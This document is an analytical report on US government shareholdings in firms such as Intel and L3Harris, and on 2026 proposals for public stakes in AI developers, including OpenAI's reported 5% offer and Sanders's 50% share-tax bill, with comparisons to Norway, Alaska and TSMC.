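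Ten months later, Trump announced that Apple would work with Intel. In a social media post, he also said that the government's stake was now worth $60 billion (CBS News' *Intel shares leap after Trump says it's working with Apple*). Lincicome writes that the announcement reportedly surprised Intel's executives, and neither company had confirmed a deal by mid-August. The news site Semafor reported in June that the two companies had been in talks for months.

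It is hard to say how much the pressure mattered, because Apple has commercial reasons to consider Intel. It depends on a single manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, for its most important chips. Cook was at the White House in early August 2025, about two weeks before the government agreed to buy its Intel shares. If the reported conversation took place then, the pressure on Apple began before the government had any financial interest in Intel.

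Apple may not have been the only target. In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast from July 2026, Sebastian Mallaby cites a New York Times report that Lutnick had called several technology executives, including Cook and Elon Musk, and asked them to consider Intel the next time they needed chips. Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX have both announced partnerships with Intel. Lincicome reports that the White House pressed them too, but Nvidia's chief executive has denied that the administration was involved in his company's deal.

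Officials would have a legitimate reason for making such calls. American companies depend heavily on Taiwan for advanced chips, and each would prefer that another company take the risk of being Intel's first big customer. Even Schmidt and Fisher, who opposed the stake, recommended such a push.

Owning shares also gives the government a financial reason to steer customers to Intel. It has about 8% of the company, counting the shares in escrow, so every $10 billion that a new customer adds to Intel's market value is worth about $800 million to the government on paper. If Intel's chips turn out to be slower or more expensive than TSMC's, Apple's shareholders and customers bear the cost rather than the government.

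Officials can also have their own money at stake. Lincicome notes that Trump has disclosed many trades in the shares of Intel and other companies that are partly government-owned or close to those that are. Lutnick's former investment firm has connections to USA Rare Earth, another company in the government's portfolio. An official with such an interest might favour a company even if the government's stake were too small to matter.

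The same doubts arise when the government is the customer. Three months after the Defense Department completed its $1 billion investment in L3Harris's rocket-motor business, the company announced two agreements, involving the administration and Lockheed Martin, to expand its production of missile propulsion systems. L3Harris described them as its largest to date. The Department needs more missiles and invested in L3Harris partly to get them, so a careful buyer could have made the same agreements. But a losing competitor can't easily find out whether the government's stake affected the decision. The Cato Institute worries that a contractor in this position would also feel less pressure to deliver on time, knowing that its government shareholder might rescue it or send it more work.

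### Selling chips to China

As a shareholder in Intel, the government benefits when the company sells more chips, wherever the buyers are. But the government also restricts sales of the most advanced chips to China because they could strengthen China's military. Datta imagines Intel designing a leading-edge chip that Chinese companies want to buy. The government would gain as a shareholder from allowing the exports, but doing so would go against a long-standing policy with support in both parties.

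Suppose Intel could sell $4 billion of such chips to China each year at a profit of $1 billion. The government's 8% claim on that profit would be $80 million a year. If investors valued the extra profit at 20 times its annual amount, Intel would be worth $20 billion more and the government's stake $1.6 billion more. That is a small amount for the US government, but an official who wants to announce a good return might still be tempted by it.

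The government's cut of Nvidia's sales to China creates a much stronger incentive, because it would bring in $1 billion in cash on the same $4 billion of sales. The arrangement began in July 2025, according to the Deccan Herald, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, asked Trump to lift the ban on selling certain AI chips to China. Trump agreed, but the government didn't issue the licences. When Huang asked for them in August, Trump secured 15% of the sales for the government. The government owned no Nvidia shares, so the conflict between earning money and restricting exports doesn't depend on ownership.

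The government's interest in Intel's share price can also conflict with its interest in the factories. By Datta's figures, the part of Intel that designs and sells its own chips has an operating margin of 26%, while the foundry lost more than $10 billion in 2025. If the two competed for the same money, the government would have a financial reason to favour chip design and a national security reason to favour the foundry.

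Jobs are another example. Creating them was one of the CHIPS Act's stated goals, but Mallaby thought Intel had cut about 15% of its workforce since the government bought in. Over the same period, Intel's share price rose almost fivefold.

### Rivals and foreign governments

A government stake can hurt companies that don't have one. Investors may see those companies as riskier, which would make it more expensive for them to raise money. Lincicome thinks this keeps out new companies and ideas, though he doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

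The magnet industry shows how these roles could conflict. Niron Magnetics, a Minnesota start-up, is developing magnets that need no rare earths. If it succeeded, the United States would depend less on China, which was the government's goal in backing the miner MP Materials. But the government would also lose money on its MP Materials shares, and it would still have to buy that company's magnets at a guaranteed price. Datta warns that officials in this position could be slow to support a better technology. He and Harrell compare the MP Materials deal to a monopoly franchise in magnet production. The comparison seems a little strong, since the government has also invested in other magnet makers, including Vulcan Elements.

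Spreading the money over several competitors reduces the problem. The Commerce Department did this with its nine quantum companies, although a company outside the nine would still be at a disadvantage. Datta also expects some companies to seek a government stake they don't need, just to keep up with rivals that have one.

Companies with a government shareholder may face suspicion or retaliation abroad, as Intel has warned its investors. The Cato Institute suggests that foreign regulators might block Intel's new factories or acquisitions, withhold subsidies, or give sensitive contracts to other suppliers. Datta adds that China could hurt the US government as an owner by telling its state-linked companies to stop buying from Intel.

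These fears are reasonable, but foreign governments don't need a US government stake as an excuse to punish American companies. In 2023 China told operators of important infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American memory-chip maker in which the US government owned no shares. EU rules on foreign subsidies cover grants as well as share purchases, so Intel's original CHIPS Act grant could also have attracted attention in Europe. Intel's revenue growth in 2026 suggests it has lost few customers so far, if any. But a boom in demand could be hiding some losses, and buyers who distrust Intel may take years to switch suppliers.

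### What research on state ownership has found

*Does Government Ownership Affect the Cost of Debt?* (Borisova and Megginson, 2011) compares the credit spreads of companies that governments had partly or completely privatised. A credit spread is the extra interest a company pays compared with a very safe borrower. Among partly privatised companies, each percentage point of ownership that the government gave up was associated with an increase of about 0.0075 percentage points in the spread. At that rate, cutting the state's stake from 30% to 20% would add about $7.5 million a year in interest for a company with $10 billion of debt.

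However, companies that the government had sold completely paid less to borrow than those it still partly owned. Lenders may value the state's backing but dislike its interference and the uncertainty of a half-finished sale. Or governments may find it easiest to sell their healthiest companies completely, in which case low borrowing costs would be a cause of full privatisation as well as an effect.

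*Government ownership and the cost of debt* (Borisova, Fotak, Holland and colleagues, 2015) examines government investments in listed companies using bonds from 43 countries between 1991 and 2010. Companies with a government shareholder generally paid higher spreads, but they paid lower ones during financial crises and when they were close to distress. This fits the idea that lenders expect the government to interfere in good times and rescue the company in bad times.

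Governments often buy into companies because the companies are in trouble, and weak companies pay higher interest rates whoever owns them. Controlling for size, debt and profits removes part of this difference, but lenders also know things that aren't in a company's accounts. The study may therefore overstate the harm that government owners do in normal times. The same problem applies to Intel, which was in trouble for years before the government became a shareholder.

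Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson (2015), in *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount*, studied 1,018 investments by sovereign wealth funds in listed companies from 1980 to 2012. Share prices rose when a fund announced its purchase, but by less than when comparable private investors bought shares. Over the next three years, the companies' sales growth and return on assets (profit relative to what a company owns) declined. The discount was larger where a fund took a seat on the board, and where funds under strict government control bought bigger stakes.

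The three economists tested whether the funds had simply chosen worse companies and concluded that this didn't explain their results. But such tests can only use information researchers can observe, and private investors may be better at spotting companies about to improve. Many of these funds also belonged to foreign states, and some of the discount may reflect host countries' suspicion of them, which wouldn't apply to the US government buying into an American company.

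The best case for minority stakes comes from Brazil. *Leviathan as a Minority Shareholder* (Inoue, Lazzarini and Musacchio, 2013) studied listed Brazilian companies in which BNDES, the national development bank, held minority stakes. These stakes were associated with a higher return on assets, and with more investment by companies that had good opportunities but little access to finance. Both benefits were much smaller for companies that belonged to large business groups, and they shrank as Brazil's financial and legal institutions developed.

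Following the same companies over time shows that BNDES didn't just pick companies that were always better, but the bank may still have bought in just as their prospects were improving. Even if the benefits are real, they arose when long-term finance was scarce in Brazil, and they faded as it became easier to get. The United States has the world's largest capital markets, so the Brazilian results are more encouraging for the government's stakes in small start-ups than for its stake in Intel.

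The American purchases since 2025 are too recent for tests like these. The three-year period that Bortolotti and his colleagues used won't end for Intel until August 2028. Until then the evidence consists mostly of share-price comparisons, such as the Cato Institute's estimate for Intel, which can't separate the effect of political favour from that of a company's own recovery.

### Does a passive stake prevent interference?

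Defenders of the Intel deal reply that a passive stake gives the government little of the power that critics worry about. CSIS says the limits on board seats and voting "temper the fear" of undue influence for now. Evidence on sovereign wealth funds gives the argument some support, because the discount was larger where funds had board seats.

The voting rules do prevent a president from using the government's votes to help remove a chief executive he dislikes. They also make it hard for a later president to use those votes to force Intel to keep an unprofitable factory open. Because these limits are in a contract, they don't depend on the good intentions of whoever is in office.

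But the administration hasn't needed votes for any of the interventions described so far. It had the threat of a tariff against Apple, control of Intel's unpaid grants, and a veto at U.S. Steel that the company had accepted to complete the takeover. Intel's agreement doesn't affect the government's powers over tariffs, export licences and federal contracts.

The voting rules also leave the government with a reason to favour the company over its competitors, because the government still gains when the share price rises. Removing that reason would require giving the government less money from the shares, or giving control of them to someone who can't influence policy. Non-voting shares, like those the Commerce Department would receive in its latest chip awards, do neither.

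### Pressure without shares

A government can put great pressure on a company without owning any of it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, asked the Defense Department for assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. The Next Web (2026), a technology news site, describes the dispute in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

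Anthropic went to court, with mixed results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

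Critics of government stakes could be blaming ownership for behaviour that would have happened anyway. Trump demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive before the government owned any of the company, and Nvidia had to share its revenue with the government, which has never been a shareholder.

Ownership still adds a lasting financial interest in one company's success, whereas a tariff threat or a contract dispute ends when the two sides settle. Anthropic's case suggests that this interest could sometimes protect a company. If the government had owned a tenth of Anthropic, the designation might have reduced the value of the government's shares, and some officials might have opposed it for that reason. Anthropic's competitors would then have had grounds to complain, since the government would have had no such reason to go easy on them.

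A company's legal options also differ. When the government acts as a regulator or a buyer, it has to rely on particular laws, and the company can ask a judge whether the government has broken them. Anthropic could challenge its designation in court because it had never agreed to it. U.S. Steel had already agreed that the government could veto plant closures, so it would have had much less to argue in court when Lutnick called about Granite City.

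## What would it mean for the public to own part of the AI developers?

The US government owns no shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, but in 2026 several people with very different politics suggested that the public should own part of companies like these. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly offered part of the company. President Trump liked the idea, and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, wrote a bill that would take half of every large AI company.

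The argument for these stakes has little in common with the argument for the Intel stake. Intel was struggling, and the alternative to its chips was imports. On the CFR podcast, Mallaby pointed out that the leading AI developers are already American and there are several, so the United States could manage without OpenAI. Supporters of public ownership mostly want the public to share the money AI makes, and some also want the public to have a say in how companies develop it.

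### OpenAI's offer

Altman first raised the idea of a government stake in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. In April 2026, OpenAI published a policy paper proposing a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen, including those with no investments, a stake in the growth that AI brings. OpenAI's page introducing the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

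The offer became more concrete on 2 July, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) reports that OpenAI also proposed that other American AI companies give similar stakes, though it was unclear whether they would agree. The shares would go into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend, according to *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* (Tom's Hardware). At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5% was worth $42.6 billion.

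The gift would dilute OpenAI's other owners. An investor whose 10% stake is worth $85.2 billion would lose about $4.3 billion. That investor could make the same complaint as Richard Paisner, who is suing Intel's directors for giving away shares. OpenAI's directors could reply that the government's goodwill is worth the shares, but then the gift would look like a payment for favourable treatment.

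The timing encouraged that suspicion. A week before the report, OpenAI had delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request. Anthropic had just suspended access to its most advanced models because of a government order to keep them from foreign nationals. An investor in both companies told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*). Altman had been raising the idea for a year, so it can't have come from the dispute over model releases, but the dispute may explain why the talks became more specific that week.

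Trump had already welcomed the idea in public. On 5 June he said the government might take stakes in AI companies and make the public "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He has talked about "pieces" of the companies going to the American public, and later in June he said a stake would make people rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, objected that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already under way.

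### Sanders's bill

Sanders announced his American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act at the start of June 2026 and released the text on 18 June. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, payable in their own shares. His office's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, sets out the main terms.

The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million of annual sales from AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. According to Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, selling a model would count as an AI service if its developer trained it with more than a set amount of computing power, which the Commerce secretary would adjust each year. A company would owe the tax within 90 days of the bill becoming law, or of meeting the definition if that happened later.

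A company with a billion shares could pay the tax by issuing another billion to the fund, which would halve every existing owner's percentage. The fund would receive each kind of share in proportion to how many exist. So if the founders hold shares with extra votes, it seems the fund would get the same number of those.

A company that also has other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days, and the fund would take half of the AI business and none of the others. The AI business couldn't own shares in the other businesses, lend them money or have the same directors. This would be very hard for Google, which uses AI throughout its search engine and runs both on the same data centres, and three months seems far too short.

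The threshold would also give growing companies a reason to stay small. A start-up with $199 million of AI sales would owe nothing, but at $200 million it would owe half of its equity. Its investors might prefer to hold back sales or move the company abroad. The bill would still tax a company that moved abroad if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders stayed the same.

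A commission of seven would manage the fund. The president would nominate its members from a list provided by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. Besides a chair and vice chair, the members would represent labour, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety.

The commission would vote the fund's shares. With exactly half the votes, it could block any proposal that needs a majority, but it would need some support from other shareholders to pass one. The fund's stake would shrink as companies raised money. If OpenAI had given the fund half its shares and then sold $20 billion of new shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the fund's stake would have fallen to about 49.2%, which in practice would still be enough to decide almost every vote.

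The fund couldn't sell its shares or use its money to bail out AI companies, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value on payments to the public and on services such as health care and housing.

### Anthropic's preference for personal accounts

Sanders's summary cites OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that his idea has support in the industry. This overstates Anthropic's position. The company's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) mentions national sovereign wealth funds only as one of several ideas that "merit further study".

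By June 2026 Anthropic had tied its recommendations to how many people lose their jobs. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes different measures for unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and an unprecedented level. Anthropic mentions "sovereign wealth models" only for the worst case, alongside a basic income, and says it is less certain about the right answers there.

For the mildest case, Anthropic prefers capital accounts, which are investment accounts owned by individuals. The government already supports some, including the Trump accounts for children. Anthropic notes that the existing accounts can hold only index funds, which buy a small piece of every company on a list. It wants the accounts to be able to hold stakes in AI companies too, and to be available to more people.

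The government wouldn't own any of the shares in these accounts, so it would have no votes to misuse and no stake to sell later. But the savers would carry the risk. A child whose account was mostly invested in one AI company could lose a large part of the money in a month, as Intel's shareholders did in October 2026. An ordinary index fund would avoid much of that risk, and would normally buy OpenAI's shares once the company had gone public and joined the index.

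Anthropic has a financial interest in this choice. Its owners would give up 5% of the company under Altman's plan and half under Sanders's bill, but nothing if households bought the shares at the market price.

| | OpenAI's reported offer | Sanders's bill | Anthropic's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public's share | 5% of each leading developer | 50% of each large AI company | Depends on what the accounts buy |
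| Source of the shares | Gift from the companies | Tax paid in shares | Bought by the accounts |
| Government's votes | Not announced | Half, through a commission | None |
| Payments | Yearly dividend | 5% of the fund's value a year | Savings belong to each person |
| Can the government sell? | Not announced | No | It owns nothing to sell |

### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

None of the plans has become law or a signed deal. Talks about OpenAI's offer were "very preliminary" in July, according to Axios, and neither the company nor the White House has announced terms since. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). If the other developers don't take part, Altman's plan would give the government a stake in only one of several competitors.

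Sanders's bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, so he would have to reintroduce it.

OpenAI has had trouble raising money. In September investors offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while the company wanted $1.5 trillion (Dina, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, 2026). By December OpenAI had cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion, lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion and postponed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). It had raised about $11 billion (Radar Digital, *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*, 2026).

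These difficulties make Mallaby's explanation of the offer more plausible. He argued in July that Altman wanted a government stake to signal to investors that Washington was on his side and would make sure OpenAI got contracts. His co-host, Rebecca Patterson, thought then that the company had plenty of access to capital. A company that can't fill a $20 billion round has more use for such a signal, but that doesn't prove Altman's motive in 2025, when money was easier to raise.

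### What the public would receive

A $42.6 billion stake in OpenAI comes to about $125 for each of roughly 342 million Americans. They would receive that only once, and only if the government gave away or sold all the shares. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value each year, as Sanders proposes for his fund, each person would get about $6 a year. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI now wants, the stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 each.

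Sanders's fund would be far larger. Bernie Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that 5% of the fund each year would provide more than $1,000 for everyone in America. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 per person. If $7 trillion buys a half stake in the companies, they must be worth $14 trillion in total. That is many times the value of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the estimate must also include chipmakers and cloud computing companies.

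Paying the dividend would be harder than the arithmetic suggests, because the fund couldn't sell shares to raise the money. Sanders told reporters that it would come from dividends paid by the companies. For the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay $700 billion to all their shareholders, more than the roughly $630 billion that all the companies in the S&P 500 paid in 2024.

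Many AI companies pay no dividends because they lose money, as Sanders acknowledged. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, according to Lichtenberg. The commission could use its votes to push companies towards paying dividends, but that would leave less money for data centres and research. People who want AI development to slow down might welcome this, but it would also make the companies less valuable and the next year's dividend smaller.

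Sanders's office also argues that if the companies' value falls, the companies would bear the losses and the government wouldn't. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but a fund that owns half of a company bears half of any fall in the company's value. If the fund fell from $7 trillion to $3.5 trillion and stayed there, the target payment would fall from about $1,000 to about $500.

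### How Norway and Alaska keep politics out

Sanders and OpenAI both point to existing sovereign wealth funds as models. Norway's is the world's largest and has unusually strict rules. It invests the country's oil and gas income only abroad, so ministers can't use it to support companies at home. It may not own more than 10% of the votes in any listed company, and its average stake, across thousands of companies, is about 1.5%. The central bank's investment arm manages the money under rules that the finance ministry sets and parliament debates. As a guideline, the government spends only the fund's expected return, about 3% a year.

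These rules reduce both the temptation to interfere and the damage if someone does. A Norwegian minister has little reason to pressure the head of an American chipmaker when the fund owns only 1% of the company. If one company fails, the fund loses little, so the Norwegian government faces little pressure to rescue the company.

Politics still occasionally affects the fund's investments. The fund refuses to own some companies on ethical grounds, and in 2025 it sold its shares in the American machinery maker Caterpillar over the use of its bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank, to which the US State Department objected. In November 2025 the Norwegian parliament suspended such exclusions while the government reviewed the rules, partly because they might have forced the fund to sell its shares in large American technology companies.

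Alaska's permanent fund also began with oil. A 1976 amendment to the state constitution requires the state to put at least a quarter of its oil royalties into the fund, and the state can spend the earnings but not the principal. The fund is worth more than $89 billion, and it paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025, according to Sanders's summary. The state invests the oil income in a broad mix of shares, bonds and property, so the fund isn't made up of shares in Alaska's oil companies and could survive the end of Alaskan oil.

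Some sovereign wealth funds are more involved in business, and several Gulf states' funds invest directly in AI developers. The United States has no federal fund of either kind. In February 2025 Trump ordered the Treasury and Commerce secretaries to plan one, aiming to lower taxes on families and small businesses and provide future economic security. AI was not among the order's stated reasons. Leddy reports that DeHaven, the Cato Institute analyst, says "no formal fund exists" and that an executive order can't create one. The shares the government has bought since then belong to separate agencies.

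Few of Norway's protections would work for a fund that owned only AI companies. The fund could easily limit its yearly spending, as Sanders's bill does, and it could have an independent manager. But it couldn't be diversified, because it would hold a handful of companies in the same industry, whose shares tend to rise and fall together. It also couldn't invest only abroad, because its purpose would be to own American companies that the American government regulates. Norway's 10% limit on the size of a holding would allow a 5% stake but not a 50% one.

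The fund could avoid some of these problems by gradually selling its AI shares and buying a broad portfolio with the proceeds, much as Alaska turned oil into other assets. The public would keep its wealth, while the government's interest in particular developers would fade. Sanders's ban on selling the shares rules this out, because he wants the fund to keep its votes.

DeHaven has a more basic objection to the comparison. Norway and Alaska saved income from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas the Sanders fund would take shares from private owners. Sanders replies that AI is also built on a public resource, because developers trained their models on humanity's books, photographs and conversations. That is a serious moral argument, but much of this material belongs to particular writers and photographers. If the debt is to them, paying them would be more direct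 than giving everyone an equal dividend. Patterson, who has worked with sovereign wealth funds for nearly 30 years, raised the practical question of where an American fund would get its capital.

### Sharing the wealth if AI replaces workers

Most people live mainly on wages. If AI could do most jobs, much of that income would go to whoever owned the AI and the machines that run it. Mallaby notes that the richest 1% of Americans already own nearly a third of the country's wealth, while the poorer half own about 2.5%. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that inequality could grow greatly even if many well-paid jobs remained, because owners might receive a much larger share of total income.

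Supporters of public ownership therefore want to spread the shares before the change happens. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues that broader ownership is key to closing the gap, since wealth will mostly go to those who "own the robots". A stake also helps with the uncertainty about AI, because if AI disappoints, the shares will pay little but workers will also need less help.

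That reasoning supports owning the companies that profit from AI, which may not be the ones that develop it. If developers compete hard, the price of using a model could fall close to its cost. Most of the gains would then go to hospitals, manufacturers and other companies that use AI, or to their customers. A fund holding shares across the whole economy would be more likely to receive the wealth it was meant to share than one holding only AI developers, which could miss it. OpenAI's phrase, a stake in "AI-driven economic growth", is broad enough to include an economy-wide fund.

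The proposed payments would also replace little of a lost wage. A typical full-time American worker earns roughly $60,000 a year, so $1,000 a year would replace less than 2% of that. Sanders expects the fund to grow with the companies, but paying everyone $1,000 a month at his 5% rate would take about $82 trillion, which would require the fund to become almost twelve times as large.

Taxes are the main alternative to public ownership. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income. Axios also lists a tax on each unit of text a model processes, and Bill Gates's 2017 idea of taxing robots. Congress can raise or lower a tax as the effects of AI become clearer, and a tax doesn't give officials a say in running companies. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan,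 Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) stresses how uncertain those effects are, which favours tools that are easy to adjust. Supporters of stakes can answer that by the time new taxes are needed, very rich owners may be able to block them, so the public should get its share while it still can.

### A public vote on safety

Sanders wants public ownership to bring a say in AI development as well as money. He told reporters that his plan goes further than Altman's because the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful AI developments. A 5% stake would give the public little say even if its shares carried votes.

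Half the votes would give the commission real power, though less directly than Sanders suggests. Shareholders don't normally vote on whether to release a model. Executives decide, and the board of directors can overrule or replace them, so the commission would have to act through the directors it helped to elect. Those directors could learn of a dangerous model months before release and delay it without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

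Owning half of every developer would also let the commission slow them all down together. A company that pauses alone for safety risks losing customers to its rivals, so each has a reason to keep going. A common owner could remove that pressure, at least among American companies. It could also use that power to stop them competing on price, though it would have to promote fair competition as well as public safety.

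More generally, the commission's goals could conflict. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and the summary doesn't rank them. Suppose a developer has a model that could do most call-centre work. Releasing it would help the company's finances and increase the dividend but put many people out of work. Four members could approve the release one year, and their successors could block the next release.

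The commission's independence would depend partly on whether a president could fire its members. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law that created the agency allows dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A president who could fire this commission's members the same way could gain great influence over half the votes in every large American AI company.

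### A regulator that profits from fast releases

In June 2026 Trump asked AI companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. The administration can hold a model back even without a licensing law, as its request to OpenAI and its order to Anthropic that month show. If the government also owned shares in these companies, it would lose money whenever a delay lowered their value.

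If a three-month delay reduced OpenAI's value by 2%, or about $17 billion, a government with a 5% stake would lose around $850 million on paper, and one with a 50% stake would lose $8.5 billion. Officials might still order the delay if they believed a model could help someone build a biological weapon. They would find it harder when the danger was uncertain, which is more common.

If every leading developer gave the government the same percentage stake, the government would have less reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic. But it would have a larger interest in the industry as a whole, and so more reason to let all of them release models quickly, which would make the safety problem worse. DeHaven's objection applies either way, since the government would still have to tax, investigate and sometimes sue companies it partly owned.

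The government already gains from AI through taxes and economic growth, and it still held models back in June, which could be offered as a defence of public stakes. But unlike taxes or growth, a stake has a share price that the president can quote on social media, as he has with Intel's.

### Pressure to rescue the companies

Some AI developers lose a lot of money. Lichtenberg reports that OpenAI projected total losses of $44 billion from 2023 to 2029, and that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. He calls a public stake in such companies a bailout.

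Neither plan would send public money to the companies at the start, because OpenAI offered shares as a gift and Sanders would take them as a tax. But if millions of people later received a yearly payment that depended on a few companies, they would have a reason to support a rescue when one of those companies got into trouble. Investors would come to expect a rescue, which would give the companies an implicit guarantee.

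Sanders's bill forbids using the fund to bail out AI companies, but Congress could pay for a rescue with other money, and the fund would be the largest shareholder in every company that might need one. A 5% stake would create less pressure for a rescue, but it could still affect lenders if they agree with Mallaby that it shows whose side the government is on.

### Can Congress tax a company in shares?

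OpenAI's offer raises few constitutional problems, because the company would agree to it. The deal would probably still need an act of Congress, according to Axios, since the CHIPS Act supplied the legal basis for the Intel stake and doesn't cover AI developers. Sanders's tax wouldn't have the companies' consent, and opponents could challenge it on at least two grounds.

The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. Income taxes are exempt, but half of a company's shares isn't income. If a court treated the levy as a direct tax on property, the tax would be unworkable, because Congress would have to collect as much per resident from Mississippi as from California, which has far more AI wealth.

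Sanders's bill calls the levy an excise, which is a tax on an activity and doesn't have to be divided among the states by population. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an excise on doing business as a corporation, but that tax took 1% of a company's income, while Sanders's would take half of its ownership. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Court upheld a tax on the undistributed profits of foreign companies and said that its decision didn't settle whether Congress can tax holdings or wealth.

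Opponents could also argue that the government would be taking private property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. Their best precedent is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). To support prices, the government had required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for it, 47% in one year. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a taking and that the growers were owed compensation.

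Supporters can reply that the raisin programme wasn't a tax, and that courts rarely treat a tax as a taking. Letting companies pay in money instead would strengthen that reply. But OpenAI's bill, at half its March valuation, would be $426 billion, so the company would have little real choice. No court has ruled on a tax like this one, and its size and form of payment are so unusual that a long legal fight seems certain.

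### Could the public's dividend be withdrawn?

Governments design these funds to last. Norway's is meant to serve future generations as well as the present one, and Alaska's is called the Permanent Fund. But both can sell their shares in any company, whereas Sanders's fund would hold shares in the same companies for as long as the law stayed in force.

Alaska is the best test of whether a government can take back a dividend, because it has paid one every year since 1982. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, and more than 80% said no. Then oil prices collapsed, leaving the state with a large deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money, so each resident got $1,022 instead of about $2,050.

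A state senator and two former legislators sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the dividend depends on the yearly budget like other spending, even though a law sets out a formula for it. Since then the legislature has set the amount each year, usually well below what the formula would give. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one, although prices had more than tripled.

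So a government can cut even a popular dividend. Much of the cut in Alaska came from inflation, because keeping a payment at the same number of dollars attracts less anger than a veto. Cutting it openly hurt Walker politically. He ended his re-election campaign in 2018, and the winner, Mike Dunleavy, had promised to restore the full payment. Dunleavy hasn't managed to, and no governor has abolished the dividend.

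A federal AI dividend would be easier to cut than Alaska's in one respect, since the state constitution protects Alaska's fund, while Congress can change an ordinary law whenever it has the votes. But Sanders's payment would reach far more voters, because it would go to the whole country and Alaska pays fewer than a million people.

A fund could sell its AI shares and keep paying households. If it exchanged its OpenAI shares for a mix of other investments, it could send out the same cheques, and most households wouldn't notice the change. Under Sanders's bill, Congress would first have to repeal the ban on selling, and the commission would lose its votes in the companies once the shares were sold.

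## What became of state shareholdings in technology companies abroad?

Taiwan, France and Italy have owned parts of major chipmakers for almost forty years. Taiwan's share of TSMC, now the world's largest contract chipmaker, fell from nearly half to about 6%. France and Italy sold most of their shares in STMicroelectronics but kept enough to choose most of its board. China has taken 1% stakes in units of its internet companies. These stakes cost almost nothing and give officials a board seat. Since 2025 several more governments have bought into chip and AI companies, mostly without saying when they will sell.

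### TSMC

TSMC began in 1987 with $145 million of capital. The Taiwanese government's Development Fund provided $70 million for 48.3% of the shares, the Dutch electronics group Philips took 27.6%, and a group of Taiwanese companies bought the rest. The government was reluctant to invest, and TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, recalls that only one senior official believed in him. The Taiwan FactCheck Center has traced what happened to the government's shares, using the fund's records and Chang's autobiography.

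Philips took the first large block of the state's shares. It had invested in TSMC on condition that it could later buy enough shares from the other owners to hold 51%, which would have made TSMC its subsidiary. It asked to do so in 1989, but after three years of talks it settled for 40%, and the Development Fund supplied the shares. The fund says this cut its stake to 26.9%, while Chang gives 30.8% in his autobiography. The fund thinks the figures may refer to different years, since it handed over the shares gradually.

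Dilution then reduced the stake to about 20% by 1997, as TSMC sold new shares to raise money and gave others to its employees. The government's holding has still grown from 66.5 million shares to 1.65 billion, because TSMC used to pay large dividends in shares, according to DPP's *關於護國神山,你該知道的事* (2023), in which Taiwan's ruling party relays the fund's account.

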